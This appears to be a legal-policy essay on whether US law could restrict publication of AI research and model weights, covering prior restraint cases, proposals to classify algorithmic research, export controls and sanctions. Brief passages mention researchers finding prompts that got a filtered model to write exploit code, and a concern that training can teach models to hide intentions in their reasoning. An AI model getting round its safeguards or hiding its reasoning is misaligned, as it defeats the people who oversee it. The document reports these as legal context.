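Mark and Scher distinguish licensing systems from classic prior restraints, in which a statute or court order forbids publication outright. A ban on a technical report would be a classic restraint, and so would a scheme for classifying AI research once the government enforced it. Officials would have to ask a judge to stop a newspaper from printing a paper, even one labeled "secret."

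Instead of blocking publication, the government could prosecute the author afterward. That is not technically a prior restraint, but a law that punishes papers for their subject would normally still face strict scrutiny.

The leading case on classic prior restraints is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The *New York Times* had begun publishing a leaked, classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in a short unsigned opinion. It wrote that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and held that the government had not overcome that presumption.

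The test that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, and only Justice White joined the opinion. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

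All six justices in the majority wrote their own opinions, so this wording never had five votes. But the other opinions were hardly more favorable to the government. Justice William Brennan's, for instance, rules out restraints based on guesswork. Congress had passed no specific law allowing the government to sue in such cases, however, and Stewart said courts would have to judge such a law if it did. A statute on AI research might therefore help the government, though nobody knows how much.

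The standard example of a permissible restraint comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Court said that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. An enemy can quickly use a sailing date to sink a ship, but someone who reads about a new training method still needs chips, data and engineers, and probably months of work, to use it.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

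In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine maintained that the information was already public. Its managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

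It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on three subjects, except what officials have declassified:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, or "born secret", even if a professor or journalist with no connection to the government works it out. James Goodale (1979), who had been the *Times*'s general counsel during the Pentagon Papers case, pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government therefore did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked Morland's information.

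The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask a court to stop a violation in advance. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary restraining order on 9 March. On 26 March he proposed mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists, and he issued a preliminary injunction when the parties did not agree to it.

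Warren wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example came from the late 1930s, when French physicists studying chain reactions neglected that the neutrons released by fission could cause further fissions. The idea seems obvious now, yet it took about a year for any nuclear physicist to notice the oversight.

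He gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers: those documents were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and this time Congress had passed a specific statute. He also saw a "disparity of risk", because a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but the result could be nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish.

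The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that "the secret is out", in the words of the court's later opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He left it in place. In September the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter explaining how the bomb worked, and the government dropped the case. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

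By then the lawsuit had itself produced secret documents. The 1979 press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* quotes government lawyers asking the court to protect their confidential filings, some of which they described as more sensitive than the article.

### What the case means for AI papers

*Progressive* establishes little more than that a federal judge was once willing to stop a magazine from publishing technical information that its author had put together privately. Warren's ruling was preliminary, and it does not bind other judges because he sat on a trial court. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make privately produced information secret from the moment it is created.

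The ruling would still be useful to a government lawyer, because Warren applied the Pentagon Papers test loosely. He found that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage, but the damage he described was that some country "could" get a bomb sooner. A good technical report also helps its readers avoid approaches that don't work. If speeding up a rival is enough to justify stopping publication, the government could try to stop the publication of a good deal of AI research.

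The table compares Morland's article with a paper on a more efficient way to train language models.

| Stewart's test | The hydrogen-bomb article | The training paper |
|---|---|---|
| Surely | Warren found that it "could" help a country | Nearly all readers would use it harmlessly |
| Direct | A country would still have to build and use the bomb | Someone would have to train a model, and then it or its users would have to do harm |
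| Immediate | It would shorten a programme lasting years | Usually months or years |
| Irreparable | Yes, if it led to nuclear war | Yes for a pandemic, less clearly for most cyberattacks |

On this comparison, the government had a weak case for stopping Morland and would have a weaker one for stopping the training paper. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. For AI, the government could show a judge the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that fell far short of a national catastrophe.

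Warren's comparison of risks also has no natural limit. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a tiny chance of it outweighs almost any loss of free speech, so the comparison could justify suppressing nearly any paper that someone sincerely feared. Stewart's test prevents this by requiring that publication "surely" cause the harm, but it could therefore fail in the case it was meant for, if the danger were real and nobody could prove it in time.

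European law allows prior restraints more readily, but a leak can defeat them there too. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an early British injunction against newspaper reports on *Spycatcher*, a former spy's memoir, but found that keeping it in place after the book came out in the United States violated freedom of expression. An injunction against an AI paper would face the same problem within hours if the paper were posted in Beijing.

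### Proposals to control algorithms like nuclear secrets

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Under the scheme they analyse, Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify types of AI research, including work done outside government. Anyone who published the classified research would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. Mark and Scher call the scheme sound policy but say they are not recommending that governments prioritise it.

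Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause a catastrophe. Mark, who did most of the legal work, was a fellow at another organisation. On its page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, MIRI describes the analysis as a starting point.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), lists measures that go further than classification and that governments might need if they decided to stop dangerous AI development. These include banning particular lines of algorithmic research, tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, and monitoring their computers. The paper also lists limits on releasing open models, because Barnett and colleagues believe that both weights and important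 algorithmic insights are very hard to control once public.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan, a draft agreement between the United States and China that other countries would later join. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, under inspection. Article VIII would also restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI, makes it much cheaper to train, or undermines the inspections. An international body would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the body review it. Prohibited work would be illegal, and countries could not allow anyone to share it, including by teaching or publishing.

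Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. An earlier draft, Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It*, was broader and would have restricted research into every approach to AI other than machine learning, however harmless.

The reason for including research is mostly arithmetic. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of H100s that can do what 16 can do today is, after t years:

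16 ÷ 3ᵗ

At this rate, a single H100 could do the job after about two and a half years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so an ordinary home computer could do the job after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Inspectors would then have to watch people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

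A sudden discovery could be worse, because nobody would expect it. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Its inventors at Google published it openly in 2017.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) addresses the same problem without restricting papers, by lowering its limits on training as algorithms improve. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years. That would rule out much ordinary research, and the limit would eventually reach home computers. The argument for restricting research is therefore strong if one accepts that governments must prevent superintelligence for decades, but much weaker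 if the aim is only to delay the misuse of a particular model by a year or two.

A partial ban would still delay progress by some time. If it cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a single H100 would take nearly seven years, instead of two and a half, to match what 16 H100s can do today.

Withholding a paper probably mattered in 1940, when physicists working with Leo Szilard held back a measurement showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear reaction. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out, so they relied on heavy water and never got enough of it. But Szilard's colleagues were few and agreed to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that the top conferences draw about 70,000 people. Many of them work in China, where laboratories have had commercial reasons to publish.

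### Obstacles the proponents concede

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the constitutionality of born secrets is unresolved. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction, and expect that the government would need hard evidence about the research it wants to suppress.

An international agreement would not remove this obstacle, because under *Reid v. Covert* (1957) a treaty cannot authorise the American government to do what the Constitution forbids. The United States might therefore be unable to keep its side of the agreement, while China could more easily ban its researchers from publishing.

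Congress would also have to pass a new statute, as it would for licensing models, and the agency in charge would then have to write rules. For normal rulemaking, Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for review of the final version. That can total 240 days, not counting drafting. At the threefold yearly rate, the computing needed for a given ability would halve in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process, and some exceptions for military matters and emergencies already exist.

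Speed would also make the rule's vagueness a bigger problem. The Atomic Energy Act defines secret information by subject, and a physicist usually knows when a calculation concerns bomb design. Under Article VIII, a researcher would have to judge whether a result "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", often before anyone had tried it on a large model. American courts tend to reject speech laws when people cannot tell what the laws forbid. The international body could answer questions about what is restricted, but it could also change the restrictions.

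Enforcement is also difficult. To convict someone of revealing a secret, prosecutors may have to confirm in open court that it is true, so officials often handle leaks through internal discipline. Such discipline gives them little power over a graduate student who has never held a security clearance. Nuclear secrecy is also easier to maintain because uranium and plutonium are scarce, whereas people can test many AI ideas on rented chips or a home computer.

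Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Funding is much the easier of the two, because the government can generally choose which research to pay for. Voluntary agreements are easier still. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed, without litigation, on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

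### Academic freedom and lost safety research

Critics of nuclear secrecy have already made most of the arguments against a ban on publishing AI research. Mark and Scher quote James Newman and Byron Miller, who had helped draft the 1946 Act and soon compared its secrecy rules to a tribe hiding the image of its war god in a walled temple. Stewart warned in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people stop taking the system seriously. Morland later objected that born secrecy covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their design, so it can prevent debate about the one policy that has put the whole nation at risk.

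Warren saw no reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb to argue about nuclear policy. That was plausible in 1979, but it does not apply well to AI, where people often argue about the technical details themselves. For example, some researchers worry that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning will teach it to hide those intentions. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer trained a model this way unless somebody describes the training.

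Safety and capability research also overlap. In 2017, partly to make AI safer, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that uses people's comparisons of a system's behaviours to train it to act in ways they prefer. The method later helped turn raw language models, which only continued a text, into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. A reviewer applying Article VIII in 2017 could reasonably have banned its publication, which would have stopped one of the most widely used techniques for getting models to refuse dangerous requests.

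MIRI's supporters could reply that the example supports their case, since a method that made models safer in small ways also sped up the whole industry's growth. They could add that the "controlled" category lets such work continue under review, and that a long halt would give safety researchers decades instead of a few hurried years. These points are fair if the halt works. But if it only silences researchers in countries that obey it, safety work slows there while development continues elsewhere.

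Academic researchers would probably have the best claims in court. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI research at universities. They also think a scholar whose work the government classified might have a right to a fair procedure for challenging the decision. Under born secrecy, a doctoral student could make a discovery alone and then be unable to publish it, teach it or put it in a thesis.

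### When a paper works as instructions

The government might argue that some papers are tools. Mark and Scher compare AI software to the plans for a skyscraper, which carry ideas from architects to builders but still have functional parts, such as fire exits, that the state can regulate. The comparison is less useful for papers, because a city can refuse to let anyone build a tower without fire exits but would have a hard time stopping an architect from publishing the drawing.

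Courts have sometimes held publishers liable for instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. The families also sought damages for the murders, not an order to stop publication.

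In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh addresses the wider problem of speech that helps people commit crimes. The same information usually helps law-abiding people too. A chemistry textbook can help a bomber, and a report on a security flaw can help both a burglar and a locksmith. Volokh would generally protect such speech, but would let the government restrict it when the speaker gives it to particular people knowing they will probably commit a crime, when it has almost no lawful use, or when it could cause extraordinarily serious harm, as with instructions for weapons that kill thousands.

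Most AI papers would fall outside these exceptions, because they have many lawful uses and their authors publish them to the world. The government would use the exception for extraordinary harm. That exception fits a paper that gives steps for making a virus more contagious, as in the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, better than a paper on training chatbots.

How far the argument goes depends on what is in the paper, as three cases show.

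DeepSeek's paper on R1, which describes a training method, is ordinary scientific speech, even though a reader can act on it. The government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test to stop its publication, and would probably fail, if only because a strong team needed about two months to match the result. A method that let anyone train a dangerous model at home in an afternoon would be a harder case, and no judge has considered one like it.

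If a paper's appendix contains runnable code, the government could leave the paper alone and restrict only the appendix, since courts often allow restrictions on what code does. But code can also express ideas, as it did in *Bernstein*. If 20 lines of Python are the clearest statement of the method, a ban on them is partly a ban on explaining it. If the appendix is a complete program that downloads data and starts a training run, the government can argue more convincingly that it is regulating a tool. Removing either kind of code would achieve little, though, because current AI models can turn a clear description of a method into working code.

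Suppose a developer publishes a report that lists the exact size of each training step, the number of examples per batch and the shares of web text, code and mathematics in the data, without any discussion. The list reads like a recipe, and it could save a competitor a lot of money. Five settings with four plausible values each make 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Engineers would never try them all on a large model, but the cost of even well-chosen small trials adds up.

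This third document gives the government its best chance to stop publication, because it could ask a judge to remove one table and leave the rest, as it asked *The Progressive* to cut only the technical passages. But the table, unlike a list of weights, still communicates something to people, since an expert can read it, disagree with it and learn from it. The Pentagon Papers test applies to tables as well as paragraphs, and publishing a table of settings is even further from causing immediate harm than publishing the design of a bomb.

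California and the European Union require the publication of training-data summaries, which would also weaken the claim that such details are too dangerous to print. Exact percentages reveal more than those summaries, but a court would want the government to explain why publishing them should be banned when publishing the summaries is mandatory.

### Research that a company publishes

Most frontier research now comes from companies, and Mark and Scher suggest that company papers might get less protection than a professor's. The judge in xAI's California case gave this argument some support by treating training-data summaries as probably commercial speech. Technical reports also help customers compare products. Developers release them on launch day to attract buyers, and include charts that show their model beating its rivals.

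But speech does not become commercial just because someone makes money from it; newspapers are businesses too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions and its use in marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when companies did it for profit. Two years later, in *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics*, a company claimed that the conclusions of a journal article were false advertising, because a competing drug company had paid for the article and used it in its marketing. A federal appeals court treated the conclusions as part of a scientific debate and rejected the claims.

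A court could well protect some parts of a company's technical report more than others. The benchmark charts and claims about price look most like advertising, so they would get the least protection. A government worried about the spread of algorithms would want to remove the pages on training methods, but those look most like science and would get the most protection.

A company's motives affect what a publication ban would do in practice more than whether it would be legal. Developers of closed models already keep many of their training methods secret to protect their business, so a ban would change little for them. It would mainly affect universities and the companies that still publish their methods, including many developers of open-weight models.

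## Published research and weights under export controls and sanctions

American export law already applies different rules to different files in a repository, without deciding whether any of them is speech. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "technology" and "software" as well as goods, so a company may need a licence to email a controlled design to Bangalore or show it to an Indian engineer in Texas. But two exclusions exempt most scientific work.

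### The exclusions for published work and fundamental research

The first exclusion covers published material. Under the current text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers drafts sent privately to editors, reviewers or foreign co-authors, if the author intends the work to become public once accepted. These drafts can include algorithms and computer-readable datasets, so a researcher could probably send reviewers a small model's weights along with the paper.

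Only restrictions on sharing the weights affect whether they count as published. Weights could still qualify under a licence that bars some companies from using the model, as long as it lets everyone share them. Meta's first LLaMA release would not have qualified, because Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied.

Section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018), protects work before publication if the researchers intend to publish their results and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Under these conditions, a professor can train a model with Chinese doctoral students without needing a licence for every conversation. This protection does not apply if the project's sponsor can veto publication.

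The EAR's fundamental research exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a company lends a university its secret weights under a confidentiality agreement, the university's findings can fall outside the EAR while the borrowed weights remain subject to it.

This exclusion doesn't fit AI companies well. OpenAI meant to publish the weights of gpt-oss but kept the training code and data secret, so before launch it could have claimed the exclusion for the weights at most. The Allen Institute has a much better claim because it publishes nearly everything.

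### The directive behind the research exclusion

The research exclusion reflects a Cold War policy, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). President Reagan issued it as the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), when officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American science for military use. A 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, had found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that little of it came from open university research.

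Reagan made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If security required control, agencies were to classify the work, and to consider doing so before awarding a grant. A scientist would then know the terms at the start and could turn the money down, unlike someone whose finished paper becomes secret under a born-secret rule.

The directive's last sentence still allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls this phrase a loophole. A memo sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies kept any power Congress had given them to control unclassified information. Export law gives them some of that power.

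NSDD-189 is therefore a promise about how officials will use their powers, and Congress can override it. It also covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, while private money pays for most frontier training. Still, the promise has lasted fairly well. The Defense Department later repeated it to its contracting officials in a memo that the Association of American Universities posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

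### May a developer publish first?

If Commerce required a licence to export a particular model's weights, the developer would need one to send them to a single engineer in Bangalore. Oddly, the published exclusion would apparently let the developer post the same weights online without a licence, even though anyone in Bangalore could then download them.

There are good reasons to exclude published technology from export controls. Requiring a license for a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing, and requiring permission to publish raises the problem of prior restraint. But the exclusion applies to technology that "has been made available", and a file doesn't meet that condition until it has been uploaded. A strict official could therefore argue that the upload itself exports unpublished technology.

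Commerce has traditionally been more relaxed about publication than the State Department, which controls weapons data under separate rules and has told people to get permission before publishing. Under official questions and answers included in the EAR until 2016, a scientist needed no licence to send a foreign journal a paper on a controlled subject, because the rules did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. So a developer whose weights fall under Commerce's rules can generally publish them without getting permission first.

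The exclusion covers only unclassified material, so it would not protect someone who posted classified weights. It also does not specify who must publish the material. If a thief posted a company's secret weights, a lawyer could argue that they were now published and free of control. A court would probably reject that argument from the thief, but people who downloaded the file later might have a better case.

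The main limit of the exclusion for published material is that it is only a regulation, so Commerce can narrow it, as it already has for encryption software and files for making guns.

### Encryption software and gun files

The encryption exception is left over from the dispute that produced *Bernstein*. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code is also public. Since 2021, publishing the source code has been enough for programs that use standard methods. A developer who posts a nonstandard cipher must also email the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency a link or a copy, but does not have to wait for an answer. The exception applies only to software, so a published paper describing the same cipher is not subject to the EAR.

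The exception for gun files is stricter. The State Department used to control files for 3D-printed guns. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce's ordinary rules would have let anyone free a gun file from control by posting it, so the Bureau wrote an exception. Litigation delayed part of the move until May 2021, when a notice in the Federal Register (2021) directed people who wanted a licence for such files to apply to Commerce.

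A posted file now stays under the EAR if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is for producing a firearm, or a frame or receiver, of a kind that Commerce controls.
- It is in an electronic format, such as the G-code that drives many machine tools.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a machine tool, 3D printer or similar equipment that would make the part.

Like New Jersey's law, the exception controls the usable file and leaves descriptions of the gun free.

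The wording is fairly easy to adapt to weights. Commerce could keep published weights under export controls if the model has a named dangerous ability and the file is ready to load into software that runs it. Technical reports, model cards and test scores would fall outside the rule, so they would not need a separate exemption.

A developer could get around the word "ready" by scrambling the weights and posting a ten-line program to unscramble them, or by putting half in each of two repositories. The gun rule has a similar weakness, but its drafters seem to have anticipated it. They give AMF as an example of a ready format, although a printer normally needs other software to turn an AMF design into instructions. A rule on weights could likewise cover files that become usable after routine conversion.

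Deciding which weights to cover is a harder problem. Commerce already had a list of controlled guns, so the exception could refer to it. The export list has had no entry for weights since the repeal of 4E091 in November 2026, so Commerce would have to write a new one. It would also need a test of what each model can do, because a single set of weights can be used for many things.

In some cases, an export rule would also restrict an American host but not the foreign developer whose model it distributes. The EAR cover anything located in the United States, including a foreign company's file on an American server. Under a rule modelled on the gun exception, Hugging Face might need a licence to send Kimi K3 to a user in France, while Moonshot AI could keep offering it from China. Americans could still download it from either. The gun exception is therefore a reasonable template for an American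 developer's unreleased model but a poor one for Chinese models.

Commerce could adopt a gentler rule modelled on the encryption exception, asking the developer of a powerful open-weight model to send it a link and the model's test results on the day of release. This wouldn't prevent any releases, but it would impose almost no burden and would probably raise fewer free-speech objections than requiring a licence.

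### The directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026, and that model was closed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable has filters that block most hacking requests, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

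Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of either model to any country or any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

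Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 and some of Anthropic's own much weaker models. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether models that remained unrestricted, "including open weight models", had similar abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

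Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government more early access to future models. OpenAI faced a milder restriction that month when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

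The directive had an immediate effect because Anthropic had not released the weights. If it had posted them on 9 June, they would have counted as published before Lutnick wrote his letter, and the directive would have come too late to restrict them. Under current rules, Commerce has more power over a closed model with strong safeguards than over an equally capable open model with none.

### Is hosted access an export?

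Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public comment.

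Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Japanese. The four members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

The bigger dispute is over the word "export". When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control. The opinions were still on the Bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

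Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under the EAR, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code.

Commerce's best reply may be that distillation lets some of the model's abilities leave the country through its answers. Harvard Law Review compares those answers to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly excludes object code. If that risk doesn't make object code a controlled release, the risk of distillation probably doesn't make a chat one either.

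One could also reply that the answers themselves are technology. The legal definition includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this arguably covers answers that would help with cyberattacks. Just Security has published a more confident view on whether export controls can apply to AI outputs: the "clear answer under existing law is yes". That seems right for an answer containing the design of a controlled weapon part, but it doesn't justify blocking a Canadian who wants help with a contract. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models, not particular answers.

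Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to the weights, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers rather than ordinary users, including some engineers the company might have needed to fix the problem.

Two points in the Harvard essay are weaker. Customers could buy only Fable's answers, and nobody outside Anthropic could obtain or pass on the model, so its wide availability does little to support the essay's suggestion that Anthropic could have used the published exclusion. The essay also treats 4E091 as rescinded when it was only unenforced, although the entry would have been no use for hosted access in either case.

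In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power now, which is fair evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and a court might have decided the question. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the urgency.

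### What export controls can still do after publication

Khawam argued in September that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are no longer a chokepoint once they are released.

On this reasoning, controls are useful where something stays scarce, and advanced chips are the clearest example. A foreign laboratory that downloads an American model still needs thousands of chips to build a much better one from it, and a company needs many to serve a model as large as Kimi K3 to the public. Chip controls can slow both, but they do little about a small model that runs on a laptop or one person running a large model on a rented server.

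Distillers need access to closed American models, so restricting that access is another possible control. Doing so through export law would require either a court's approval of the theory behind the June directive or a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

The Entity List is less useful than it sounds because it does not block access to published technology. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, the company lost Google's own apps for new phones because Google needed a licence to supply them. But Huawei could keep using the open-source part of Android, which was already public and therefore outside the EAR. A listed Chinese AI laboratory could likewise keep downloading American open weights, papers and code. It would lose American chips and private technical help, which matter more to a laboratory training large models.

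### Emergency sanctions and "informational materials"

Export controls do not usually stop Americans from receiving things. A president who wanted to keep Americans from using a Chinese laboratory's work would more likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block dealings with foreign persons and their property after declaring an emergency. The Treasury's sanctions office enforces most such orders, but Commerce's powers over technology supply chains also come from an IEEPA order. The rules that Commerce drafted against Chinese models in 2025 therefore had the same limits as sanctions.

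One of those limits is the Berman Amendment, informally named after Representative Howard Berman, which Congress passed in 1988. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 1994 Congress widened it to cover every format and means of transmission. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. It makes exceptions for espionage and for some items under export control.

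Harvard Law Review points out that the export statute has no limit equivalent to the Berman Amendment, which binds the president until Congress changes it. Export law protects published work only through a regulation, which Commerce can rewrite.

The most relevant rulings concern TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on dealings with the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and Commerce planned to make app stores drop TikTok on 27 September. That day Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the measure. He found that the videos, photographs, art and news people shared on TikTok appeared to be informational materials. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not content, but Nichols thought a ban on downloads would restrict the content at least indirectly.

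On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, also relied on the Berman Amendment when she blocked a wider set of restrictions at the request of three people who made videos on TikTok. Nichols reached a similar result in December. All of these rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021 before an appeals court ruled. In 2024 Congress passed a separate statute on TikTok, to which the amendment didn't apply because it limits only the president's emergency powers.

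In a sanctioned laboratory's repository, the technical report is clearly exempt because it is a publication. The model card and test results should be exempt for the same reason. Source code that the laboratory has already posted is probably exempt too, though a court might see some programs mainly as tools.

Weights are a harder case. A developer could point to the CD-ROMs in the law's list, but would meet the same objection as Paradis's compact disc, that weights are useful mainly for the new text they produce. The TikTok rulings don't help much with that objection, because TikTok's videos already existed and came from other people, many of them abroad, so blocking the app blocked their exchange. If an American runs Kimi K3 on a computer in Ohio, that computer generates the answers, so blocking the weights would prevent the American from producing them but wouldn't stop any answer at the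 border.

The better argument is that the weights are themselves information, "regardless of format", and that people study them as well as run them. This argument might succeed for a research model, but no court has ruled on it for any model. Legion made a similar argument about Fable in its suit against Commerce.

Treasury also reads the exemption narrowly. Its rules generally protect only materials already complete at the time of the transaction, not work an American does to create or improve them. In 2003 officials told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors. Publishers sued, and in December 2004 Treasury gave general permission for most ordinary publishing work.

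The table applies these rules to a Chinese laboratory under IEEPA sanctions. The last three rows are predictions.

| What an American wants | Would the Berman Amendment protect it? |
|---|---|
| Technical report, model card or test results | Yes |
| Source code that is already public | Probably |
| Weights that are already public | Unsettled |
| Paid access to the laboratory's hosted model | Probably not, because it is a service |
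| A joint project to build a new model | No |

Officials can write a ban that reflects these differences. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to bar Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The ban did not cover Kaspersky's threat reports and training courses where these were purely informational or educational. A ban on a Chinese laboratory's models could similarly exclude its papers.

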